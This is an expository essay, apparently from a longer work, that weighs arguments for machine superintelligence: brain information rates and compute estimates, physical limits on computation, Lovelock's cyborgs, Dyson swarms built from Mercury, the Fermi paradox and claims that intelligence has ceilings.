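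The cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. The brain uses about one bit in every 100 million. Meister described this ratio to The Transmitter as "the largest unexplained number in brain science". He and Zheng suggest that the first nervous systems steered animals towards food, which requires following only one path at a time, and that human thought inherited this restriction.

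The main dispute is over which signals to count. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister's argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, but that they had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including those, he said, would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, a brain implant company with an interest in the answer, calculates that posture alone requires about 465 bits a second, if 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and change them ten times a second. That figure is too high because successive positions are not independent; an elbow's position now largely determines where it will be a tenth of a second later. Zheng and Meister avoided the same mistake when they counted the information in English text instead of the number of keys on the keyboard.

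In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) points out that all the measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies on fixed tasks, so they don't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. But Jiang thinks a stream many orders of magnitude faster is unlikely, since the brain evolved to control a body that moves at its present pace.

If Zheng and Meister are right, Kurzweil's merger of people and machines becomes harder to defend. Elon Musk has said he founded the brain-implant company Neuralink partly because fingers are too slow for communicating with computers. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate at about 10 bits a second through any interface, so a telephone would be fast enough. A connected computer might still do a great deal of thinking for its owner, but the owner could follow very little of it.

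A rate in bits per second doesn't measure the quality of a decision, so the result is weaker support for Zheng and Meister's prediction that machines will excel at every task people now do "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". By their typing formula, a program that printed a hundred words a second would score 500 bits a second even if the words were not worth reading. A chess player who takes three minutes to choose among 35 legal moves produces about 0.03 bits a second, whether the player is a beginner or a grandmaster.

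### What machines can do that brains cannot

Machines have some advantages that brains lack entirely. A trained neural network is a list of numbers that record the strengths of its connections, so anyone with the file and suitable hardware can make an exact copy. A surgeon's skill can't be copied this way, so a hospital that wants a second surgeon has to wait years while another person trains.

Copies can also learn together. Engineers give each copy a different share of the training data. Each copy computes how its numbers should change, the system averages those changes, and every copy applies the result. Each copy therefore learns from the data given to the others. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger might not be a bad outcome for a system that could first pass on what it had learned.

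Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, adds that a machine can work without sleep, be given more memory and processors, and have its code edited. An engineer can read and change any number in a neural network, but a surgeon can't do either with the strengths of a patient's synapses.

These advantages are the most secure part of the case because they don't depend on any estimate of how fast the brain computes, but they are smaller than they first appear. Identical copies make identical mistakes, so a thousand of them would check one another less well than a thousand people would. Engineers can change any number in a network, but they rarely know which ones to change. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about people, who can read their own DNA but don't understand how it produces their intelligence.

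### How much computation a brain does

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) estimated what hardware a machine would need. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods, according to his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). He measured computing speed in FLOP/s, the number of additions, multiplications and similar operations a machine performs each second.

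- The *mechanistic method* counts signals between neurons. If 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses each pass on between 0.1 and 1 signal a second, the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- The *functional method* starts with a part of the brain whose work computers can already do. Moravec chose the retina, which detects edges and movement. He judged from robot vision programs that a computer would need about 10⁹ instructions a second to do the same, and multiplied by 100,000 because the brain is about that much larger. This gave him 10¹⁴.
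- The *limit method* uses the brain's energy supply to calculate the most computation it could possibly do.
- The *communication method* compares the traffic between neurons with the traffic between the parts of a computer.

The limit method depends on a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. To turn this into a limit on FLOP/s, Carlsmith has to assume that a computer doing the brain's work would need no more than about one operation for each bit the brain erases.

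Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. Other estimates vary almost as widely. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle gave 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1989, Kurzweil gave 10¹⁶ in 2005, and Bostrom gave a maximum of about 10¹⁷.

The methods disagree because they measure different things. The mechanistic estimate depends on how much of a neuron's chemistry matters to thought, which nobody knows. The functional estimate assumes that the rest of the brain resembles its best-understood part. The limit method gives only a ceiling, and real neurons operate far below it. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements in blowflies of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of visual information, some 17 million times Landauer's minimum. If a human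 brain used all its 20 watts to process information at the same energy per bit, it would process 4 × 10¹⁴ bits a second, close to Moravec's figure and to Carlsmith's central one. The agreement may be partly luck, since the energy used per bit differs between species and between parts of the brain.

By Carlsmith's central estimate, hardware is no longer the obstacle. The Frontier supercomputer reached about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022, a thousand times what he thinks is probably enough. The condition about software is the difficult part, since nobody had a program that would make Frontier think like a person.

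### How much further physics allows

Takahashi estimates that a modern computer uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules to switch one bit, a few thousand times Landauer's minimum. He concludes that physics doesn't rule out an everyday device with the computing power of a brain, but that machines far more capable than people would need a great deal of energy if they used conventional digital hardware. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, so computers that never erased anything could in principle avoid it, though Takahashi says it is uncertain when they might become available.

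Kurzweil took the much more distant limit from Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000). In quantum mechanics, a system with energy *E* needs a time of at least π*ħ*/2*E* to change into a clearly different state, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd counted each such change as one operation. A kilogram of matter contains *mc*², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. That is more than 10³⁵ times Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain.

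No engineer expects to get near this figure, because the machine would have to convert its entire mass into energy for computing. In ordinary matter, almost all of that energy remains in the mass of the atoms. Releasing it would produce as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb, and Lloyd's computer would have to contain it while running at about a billion degrees. The computer would also have to remove the heat produced by correcting its errors. Engineers will face problems with materials, cooling and cost long before they reach the limit he found.

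### Would fewer limits mean better thought?

The computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that "speed alone does not bring increased intelligence". Like Vinge, he gives the example of a dog that thinks very fast and still can't play chess. Yampolskiy replies that intelligence tests are timed, so a faster mind would score higher. He adds that an old processor too slow to recognise live speech could recognise it if sped up. He also suggests that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess, but admits that this is speculation until someone can simulate a dog.

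The processor example supports Walsh, because a faster chip helps only if someone has already written the speech program. But the dog is a poor comparison for a machine that already thinks as well as a scientist. If that machine ran a thousand times faster, it could do a thousand years of thinking in a year, and few people would deny that it had passed human limits. Walsh's objection applies mainly to the earlier step, in which more hardware is supposed to turn a less capable mind into one as capable as ours.

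The brain is also extremely energy-efficient. At Carlsmith's central estimate, it performs 5 × 10¹³ operations a second for each watt, about a thousand times as many as Frontier. But a machine that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would need only 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. That is less than most wages in rich countries. Inefficiency on this scale would limit how many such machines people could run at once, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building one.

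Whether people also learn from less data than machines depends on how the data are counted. Xie and Alanwar collect estimates that a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20. Large language models train on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as many. But the AI researcher Yann LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times as much as the text in the largest training sets. If people keep only 10 bits a second, as Zheng and Meister believe, four years of experience comes to less than 160 megabytes, several million times smaller than LeCun's figure.

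Brains also start with whatever evolution has built into them. Griffiths compares this to *pre-training*, in which engineers train a network on a large body of data before teaching it a particular task.

Griffiths makes a deeper objection to treating the brain's limits as handicaps. He argues that they produced the abilities we call human intelligence:

- People have little *time* to learn, so they need good built-in assumptions that let them learn from a few examples. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived.
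- They have one brain with a fixed amount of *computation*, so they break problems into smaller goals and reuse old solutions.
- They can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they developed language, teaching and institutions that accumulate knowledge. He traces these to limited *communication*.

Computers have found a solution of no more than 20 moves for every arrangement of the Rubik's cube, but those solutions are stored in an enormous lookup table with little structure that a person could learn. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet. Griffiths expects a machine without our limits to have "a different flavor of intelligence". He expects machines that face the same limits, such as a space probe with little power and a slow radio link to Earth, to resemble us more.

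Griffiths's argument leaves room for machines that surpass us. He writes of "potentially superhuman machines", and a machine that solves the cube in 20 moves outperforms people who need 50. But his argument counts against the idea that a machine with more speed and memory would simply be a better version of a person. If people learn quickly because they have little data, giving a machine more data removes the reason for it to learn quickly.

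Machines also have limits. Griffiths says that a system with enough computation doesn't need smaller goals, because it can plan all the way to the end, but no real computer can do this for most problems. Go has far more possible games than any machine could examine, so even the best Go programs ignore most of them. Many language models now work through problems in written steps, much as people do. They learned from text that people wrote under human limits, and may have picked up some of our methods from it.

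Xie and Alanwar make a similar distinction about language. Separate minds need a shared code because they have no common memory, and the code is slow because people are slow. They argue that a machine that talks to people still needs the code, but can drop the slow pace when it works alone or with other machines. If they are right, machines can keep some of the products of human limits without having those limits. Still, nothing would lead a machine to develop a human ability that neither its task nor its training required, so it could far surpass people at many kinds of work yet fall short of AGI.

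## The argument that machine intelligence will come to direct nature

Kurzweil, Moravec and the British scientist James Lovelock all thought that machine intelligence would eventually take charge of natural systems, though they disagreed about which systems and for what purpose.

### Kurzweil's six epochs

Kurzweil makes the largest claim. *The Singularity Is Near* divides the history of the universe into six epochs. Each epoch has a new way of handling information and, as in his law of accelerating returns, supplies the tools for the next.

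| Epoch | Where the information is | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms | DNA |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons | Technology |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software | Machines that master the methods of biology |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines together | A much larger, mostly nonbiological intelligence |
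| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere | |

In Kurzweil's scheme of six epochs, we live in the fourth, and the singularity begins the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and rearranges the matter and energy it reaches so that they compute as well as physics allows. Kurzweil calls this the "ultimate destiny" of the universe. He kept the six epochs in his 2024 book, as Krohn (2025) describes in *The Six Epochs of Intelligence Evolution*.

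The first four epochs describe the past, and the last two are forecasts. The past is only weak evidence that the last two will follow, because we know of only one planet where the sequence has occurred, and even there most life took no part in it. Plants and bacteria, which make up most of the living matter on Earth, have lived without brains for billions of years.

### Machines that leave and machines that stay

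Moravec expects humanity's machine descendants to move out into space, so the Earth's climate need not concern them for long.

Lovelock expected intelligent machines to stay on Earth, at least at first. In the 1970s he and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. His book *Novacene* (2019) applies the hypothesis to machines. In an extract from it, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Lovelock, 2020), he uses "cyborg" to mean a wholly electronic being that has designed and built itself, starting from today's AI systems. He expected cyborgs to become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people, and to see us roughly as we see plants. But he didn't expect a war, because "initially at least" the cyborgs would need living things to keep the planet cool.

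Lovelock's concern is that the planet's cooling system could fail. Living things have removed carbon dioxide from the air for billions of years and buried it as chalk and limestone, which has kept the Earth cool while the Sun grew brighter. *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, argues that an asteroid or a giant volcano could disable this system, and that a warm Earth would be less likely to recover than a cool one. If the surface of the ocean reached about 40°C, evaporation would fill the air with water vapour, which traps heat, causing more evaporation. He puts the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at an average temperature of 47°C and says that "even silicon-based intelligence" could not survive beyond it.

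Many computer chips run well above 47°C every day, so his limit makes sense only as a point of no return, after which the planet keeps heating until the oceans turn to steam. He thought the Earth was very unlikely to reach it in the imaginable future, but he wondered whether even an average of 30°C might be enough to speed up the heating.

In BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, Lovelock said the cyborgs would be "obliged to join us" in cooling the planet, in their own interests. They would have this reason only while they live on Earth and have no better way to cool it than forests and plankton. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, a review of the book, reports that he also expected them to try other kinds of geoengineering. If those worked well enough, the cyborgs could manage without us. He seems to have accepted this, since he told Euronews (2019) that the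 Novacene would "probably be the final era of life on Earth". The alliance he describes is therefore temporary, and a machine that followed Moravec's plan and left Earth would have no reason to join it.

### Intelligence as a property of a planet

Three scientists who study life in the universe treat the whole subject differently. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that operates at the scale of a planet and forms part of how the planet's systems work. They describe four stages:

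- With an *immature biosphere*, as on the early Earth, life is too sparse to affect the planet much.
- With a *mature biosphere*, life changes the air and oceans, and those changes affect life in turn, which may help to keep conditions stable.
- With an *immature technosphere*, technology changes the planet by accident, in ways that threaten the civilisation that uses it. They place the Earth here today.
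- With a *mature technosphere*, a civilisation deliberately adjusts its own activity so that both it and the biosphere can last.

They illustrate the third stage with a ratio from climate models of imaginary civilisations:

γ = (S × P × N) ÷ (B × ΔT)

Here S is how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, P is the carbon dioxide each person produces, N is the largest population the planet can support, B is the natural birth rate, and ΔT is the temperature change the civilisation can tolerate. When γ is above one, the civilisation heats the planet faster than natural processes such as the weathering of rock can respond. In one run, the population halved within three centuries of the climate starting to shift. The models are very simple, so the timing means little, but the ratio shows why more intelligence could help or harm, since inventions can raise P by letting people use more fossil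 fuel or lower it by replacing that fuel.

Frank and colleagues think a mature intelligence learns the limits of the systems around it and keeps within them, whereas Kurzweil expects it to rearrange whatever it reaches. They also doubt that a single ruler, however benevolent, could count as a planetary intelligence, because the control would still be local. A superintelligence that ran the climate from one data centre would therefore not qualify. In OpenMind's *Planetary Intelligence*, Walker writes that intelligent individuals "may be a passing evolutionary phase" on the way to a collective intelligence that can act deliberately on a global scale. Her view resembles Moravec's, except that her collective is a network that includes people and other living things.

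### What people have already done to the planet

All these writers assume that knowledge lets a small cause steer a large flow of energy or matter, a premise also central to the physicist David Deutsch's account of knowledge. In nature, for example, the genes in a microbe weigh almost nothing, yet they control chemical reactions that, repeated across the oceans, shape the atmosphere. About 2.5 billion years ago, cyanobacteria released oxygen that built up in the air as a by-product of photosynthesis.

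Humans are a better test, since we do have knowledge. Frank and colleagues report that people have altered more than half of the Earth's land surface and move about 8 million tonnes of phosphorus a year, compared with a natural flow of 1.1 million. Humans use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The carbon dioxide we have added to the atmosphere reduces the heat escaping to space by about 2 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, or 10¹⁵ watts in total. By adding to a gas that makes up less than a thousandth of the air, people have therefore redirected about fifty times as much energy as they use.

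This confirms that small causes can have very large effects, but nobody chose this effect. People burned coal and oil for heat and transport, and warmed the planet as a side effect. Their record with other species is similar. Hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon, once perhaps the most numerous bird in North America, though probably few of them meant to.

Deliberate control is rarer. Doctors and governments eradicated smallpox by 1980 with a vaccine and a worldwide campaign to find every outbreak. Governments also agreed to phase out the CFC gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Both successes depended on a good understanding of the problem and on the cooperation of almost every country. Climate scientists have understood the cause of global warming for decades, yet emissions have continued. More intelligence might produce a cheaper fuel or a better treaty, but lack of knowledge is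 no longer the main reason warming continues.

### How much power would it take?

An intelligence that directs nature can use far less energy than it controls. In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, however, the intelligence would use that energy to compute. Electricity use today gives some idea of how far away that is.

The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, which is an average of 55 gigawatts. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so data centres use about one part in two million of that. To reach 1%, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, their use would have to grow about 22,000-fold, which takes a little over 14 doublings. Their use grew by about 17% between 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it would double every four and a half years and reach 1% in about 64 years, near the end of the 2080s.

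A computer turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts is about 2.4 watts per square metre, slightly more than the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added so far. The planet would have to warm by about 0.6°C to radiate that much extra heat. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and this and similar effects would bring the total closer to 2°C. After another thirty years of growth at the same rate, the data centres would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The average temperature would rise by more than 45°C, taking it well beyond Lovelock's limit.

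How much power use heats the Earth also depends on the source of the power. Nuclear reactors, fossil fuels and power beamed down from space all add to the heat the Earth must radiate away. A solar panel on the ground adds much less, because it mostly uses sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway.

This calculation shows the size of the gap but is useless as a forecast, because it extends the change between two years over more than sixty. If growth were 10% a year instead of 17%, data centres would take about 105 years to reach 1%, and at 30% they would take 38. At 17% a year, by the early 2050s they would need as much electricity as the whole world generates now, so either growth will slow or people will have to build power stations faster than they ever have. Chips will probably also do more computation per joule, so computing could grow much faster than its electricity use.

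Heat is therefore a strong objection to covering the Earth with computers, but only a weak one to machine intelligence itself, because computation that would overheat the Earth could be done elsewhere. The Sun gives off about three billion times as much power as the Earth absorbs, and nearly all of it goes past the planets into space.

### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out how a civilisation might collect that power. They use "exploratory engineering", which means studying what known physics permits and what future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature and automate any task that can be done. They allow a few thousand years for AI and self-copying machines to arrive.

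Their design is a *Dyson swarm*, a very large number of separate mirrors and power stations orbiting the Sun. The material would come from Mercury, which is mostly metal and already close to the Sun. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere with the radius of Mercury's orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They think the mirrors could be far thinner.

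The work proceeds in a loop:

1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. The panels power mining machines and electric launchers, which throw rock and metal into space.
3. Factories turn the material into new collectors and put them in orbit around the Sun.
4. The collectors beam their power back to Mercury, where it drives more mining.

They assume that the collectors deliver a third of the energy in the sunlight they catch, that a tenth of that energy is used to lift material, that half of the material is usable, and that each batch takes five years to process and place. Lifting a kilogram out of Mercury's gravity takes about 9 million joules.

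A rough calculation shows why the process is so fast. At Mercury's distance, a square kilometre of collectors catches 9 billion watts. A third of this power reaches the machines, and a tenth of that goes to lifting material. The remaining 300 million watts can launch 33 kilograms a second, or about 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that material is usable, enough for 670 square kilometres of collectors. Each five-year round therefore multiplies the collecting area several hundredfold, and about six rounds would cover the whole sphere. The paper's fuller calculation takes Mercury apart completely in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material leaving in the last four years. Overcoming Mercury's gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in about 80 minutes.

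Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details hardly matter as long as the loop works, and this is true of most of their numbers. If each round took fifty years, the job would take about three centuries, which is still very short by astronomical standards. But if the machines needed even one part that only factories on Earth could make, the swarm would grow only as fast as those factories could supply it. The whole estimate also depends on machines that can copy themselves from raw rock, which nobody has built.

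The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, calls exploratory engineering fun but "easy to criticize", and the obvious first criticism of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to dismantle Mercury is heat. If the launchers wasted only a tenth as much energy as they put into their cargo, the waste during the last four years of the schedule would come to about 19 million watts for every square metre of the planet's surface. To radiate that away, the surface would have to reach about 4,300 kelvin, which is hotter than the boiling point of iron. If the machines kept the surface at 1,000 kelvin instead, shedding the same heat would take about 1,300 years. They might do better by carrying heat away with the cargo, or by breaking the planet into pieces with more surface. Armstrong and Sandberg mention only the difficulty of cooling the core. This objection doesn't refute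 their argument that a civilisation could dismantle a planet, but the work would probably take longer than they estimate.

A finished swarm would also need maintenance. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) describes work by the astronomer Brian Lacki, who finds that such swarms have trouble lasting. To catch light in every direction, the collectors need orbits tilted at many different angles. Orbits of the same size but different tilts cross, so the collectors will eventually collide unless something keeps steering them. A civilisation that can take a planet apart could presumably do this, but it would have to continue for as long as it wanted to keep the swarm.

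### Control over long distances

The swarm is meant to power launches to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg choose a self-copying payload of 30 grams, including its AI system, reasoning that an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak. If the probes used fusion rockets to slow down on arrival, sending two to each of 760 million galaxies would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output. If each payload weighed 500 tonnes, their upper limit, the same launches would take 11,400 years of that output. They consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust between galaxies the weakest part of the plan. With ten times as much dust, probes would have difficulty getting beyond our own small group of galaxies.

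Unless there is a way around the speed of light, intelligence from Earth cannot spread through most of the universe in the way Kurzweil describes, because space is expanding and distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Probes launched now at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion galaxies, or some 2.4% of the bright galaxies in the observable universe. Kurzweil admits that getting around the speed of light is "highly speculative", though he sees hints that it may be possible.

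Signal delay, which would already slow a planet-sized machine, is a far greater obstacle at these distances. A message takes more than six minutes to cross a swarm the size of Mercury's orbit and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. A galaxy full of machines would therefore contain many separate minds, which might develop different goals. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that a civilisation could set the probes' instructions before launch. Because it would send probes directly to their targets, there would be at most two or three generations between the first launch and the last colony, which leaves little room for change. But the instructions would have to be right from the start, because a later correction would take thousands or millions of years to arrive.

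On Earth, unpredictability is a bigger obstacle than distance. Weather is *chaotic*, meaning that small errors in measuring it grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, forecasting thirty days further ahead requires measurements about 33,000 times as accurate. A more intelligent forecaster with better instruments would need the same improvement in accuracy to add another thirty days.

Control doesn't always require prediction, however. A thermostat keeps a house warm without a weather forecast, because it reacts to the temperature. Lovelock's Gaia works in the same way, through feedbacks that no organism understands. An intelligence that wanted to cool the Earth could reflect some sunlight, measure the result and adjust, without knowing whether it would rain in Paris next month. Chaos mainly rules out detailed control, such as choosing the path of every storm. It is a weaker obstacle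 to changing averages such as the global temperature, which people have already raised by accident.

### Being able to and wanting to

Someone who accepts the engineering can still doubt that anybody would want to carry it out. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that a civilisation doesn't need to agree on a plan to expand, because one group that wants to spread is enough if nobody stops it. Others might leave to escape a government or survive a disaster. A government might send out its own probes to stop them, and a cautious civilisation might occupy the galaxies before a rival did.

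These are good reasons to expect some expansion, if expansion takes few resources, but they don't lead to Kurzweil's sixth epoch. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that "police probes" could sit quietly in each galaxy and prevent anyone else from using it. A civilisation that did this would control a huge region of space and leave almost all of it unchanged. Frank and colleagues would expect a mature civilisation to show restraint anyway, because those that don't learn it tend not to last. That may be true of a civilisation on a single planet, but one that could move elsewhere would have less need to learn restraint.

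### The absence of aliens

If intelligence naturally spreads through space, it is strange that we see no sign of intelligence from elsewhere. Astronomers call this the *Fermi paradox*, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was.

Kurzweil concludes that we are probably alone in the universe. He reasons that a civilisation needs only a few centuries to go from its first machines to the singularity, and then expands outward. The work of any civilisation even slightly older than ours, on the scale of cosmic history, should therefore already be visible across the sky. Since we see nothing, he infers that nobody is ahead of us and that filling the universe with intelligence is our task. Lovelock similarly argues that if anyone had built cyborgs before us, they would be everywhere by now and astronomers would easily detect them.

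Both arguments take it for granted that advanced intelligence expands and that we would notice, which is a large part of what Kurzweil needs to show. Without that assumption, the silence has other explanations:

- *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that no civilisation can keep up exponential growth. Slower-growing ones might be just as intelligent and capable, but would not have reached us.
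- *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) reports simulations in which artificial intelligence dominates the Milky Way in most cases. It argues that such a galaxy could still look silent to us, while calling its own discussion "speculative at best".
- Armstrong and Sandberg point out that we would be unlikely to notice a single Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy, and that a civilisation that wanted to spread unseen could do so fairly easily.
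- They also mention a technology ceiling. Perhaps nobody can automate enough of the work, or build machines that last long enough, to cross such distances.

Their calculations make the puzzle harder, because probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than 2.5 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. If we are the first, intelligent life must be far rarer than it would need to be if probes could reach us only from within our own galaxy. If the explanation is instead a limit on technology, the same limit would apply to our machines.

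The silence is therefore poor evidence that our machines will fill the cosmos, and may be evidence against it. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that civilisations like ours always fill the sky with visible works, and a 50% chance that they never do. If they never do, the sky will be silent however many civilisations there are, but if they always do, it will be silent only if none came before us, which she thinks has a 10% chance. After seeing nothing, she should lower the chance that they fill the sky from 50% to about 9%.

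A defender of Kurzweil can reply that we could only have evolved in a place nobody had taken over, so it is less surprising than it looks that we see no sign of other civilisations around us. This is a fair point about our own neighbourhood, but it is less convincing for distant galaxies, because people could have evolved here even if someone had rebuilt those. Kurzweil could also argue that intelligent life is extremely rare, in which case seeing no sign of others would hardly count against him. He might be right, but he would then need another reason to believe that the one civilisation we know of will spread.

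## The view that intelligence has ceilings or is not a single scale

Kurzweil, Moravec and Lovelock all treat intelligence as a quantity that can rise far above the human level. Some critics deny that intelligence has a single scale. Others accept a single scale but think people may already be near the top of it, or that people with good tools can keep up with any machine. Most of these critics expect machines to become very capable and doubt only that they will far surpass people.

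### Many abilities

The writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that calling a machine smarter than people is meaningless, because intelligence is a collection of different abilities. Suppose a person scores 7, 5 and 6 on three of them and a machine scores 9, 4 and 8. The machine has the higher average, but the person comes out ahead if the second ability counts ten times as much as each of the others. The ranking depends on the weights, and facts about the two minds don't determine which weights to use.

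Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, so a single number such as IQ summarises a person's mental ability fairly well. But machines needn't follow the same pattern. A program that passes a law exam may lack abilities that almost every human who passes it has, so we can infer less from its score than from a person's.

However, the weights matter only when people and the machine each score higher on at least one ability. If the machine scored 9, 6 and 8, its overall score would be higher under any weighting. "Exceeding human intelligence" can therefore mean being better at every ability that matters, and the usual definitions of HLMI and superintelligence already work roughly this way. This makes the claim clear but harder to establish, since it is false if people are still better at even one important ability. Someone also has to decide which abilities matter.

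Kelly could reply that no mind can be best at everything, because a design that excels at one task does less well at another. That is true for a fixed amount of hardware and energy. But a company can run a chess program, a translator and a protein model, with another program to choose between them, and an employer who wants the work done won't care whether this counts as one mind.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodies arguments like Kelly's. The paper, dated 1 April, replaces intelligence with size and "proves" that no machine can ever be larger than a person. One of its seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" could mean height, weight or volume, so talk of larger machines is meaningless. Another is that people can already be any size, since they can stand on a chair or put on a thick sweater. A third is that a machine and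 a person together will always be larger than the machine alone.

Having many dimensions does not make intelligence impossible for machines to surpass. Size also has many dimensions, such as height and weight, and container ships are larger than people. But a ship is larger by every measure, so the choice of measure makes no difference, and the comparison gives no reason to believe that a mind could lead on every dimension of intelligence. We also have no agreed measure of good judgement or taste, as we do for size, so a machine might surpass us in those without anyone being able to show it.

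### Limits close to ours

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. One of his reasons is that intelligence may have limits of its own, beyond the physical limits on hardware. He compares them to Dunbar's number, an estimate, based on the brain and group sizes of primates, that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is either close to its limit or far below it.

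Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be so distant that machines will never reach them in practice. Neither man offers a measurement of where they lie. But if we have no idea where they are, it would be a coincidence for them to lie just above the level that evolution reached with a brain that had to fit in a skull.

Some games have a known ceiling. In 2007 researchers solved checkers by proving that perfect play from both sides ends in a draw. Yampolskiy cites this as a task where no further improvement is possible, and even a superintelligence could only draw against a program that plays perfectly. Most adults have already reached the ceiling in noughts and crosses.

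Human chess players turned out to be well below the ceiling on chess skill. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top*, Scott Alexander uses handicaps to estimate the distance. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have put the human back in front. Programs can now give top players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns. The best human play is therefore at least that far from perfect, and nobody could have measured the gap before the programs existed.

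Some problems stay hard however fast computers become. One example is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. If a computer could just manage to check them all, a computer a million times faster could check every route for only 24 cities. Walsh concludes that even exponential progress cannot overcome problems like this.

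But nobody has to check every route. Computer scientists have found a tour of 1.9 million places around the world that is provably within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, so a machine that found the perfect tour would save almost nothing. Walsh accepts that such shortcuts often work, but points out that they have limits. For example, if we want the largest group of people in a big network who all know one another, no fast method can guarantee an answer close to the best one, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong.

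Yampolskiy says that better answers to such problems will come from more hardware, not more intelligence. But much of the progress on the travelling salesman problem came from people inventing better methods, which suggests otherwise. Yampolskiy also suggests that quantum computers, or some undiscovered kind of machine, might avoid these limits. Most computer scientists don't expect quantum computers to solve the hardest of these problems quickly.

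Other problems have no general solution. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running. Yampolskiy reasonably replies that a machine doesn't need to solve unsolvable problems to count as superintelligent, because there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. Turing's result also applies to people who work by following rules. The result could keep machines close to the human level only if people had already solved nearly everything that can be solved.

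### Minds that are already universal

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that a person can, in principle, understand anything that any mind can. He compares people to ordinary computers, which can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations works the same way, so a mind has either all of it or none. If he is right, a machine could differ from us only in speed and memory, and we can use machines to increase our own.

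Deutsch believes AGI is possible and that such a machine would be a person. But he rejects Bostrom's idea of a quality superintelligence, as opposed to a merely faster one.

Yampolskiy uses a closely related idea to defend the singularity. He cites the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper could compute exactly what a computer can. He says this is why some experts treat human-level intelligence as special rather than as one more point on a scale that runs upwards from cockroaches.

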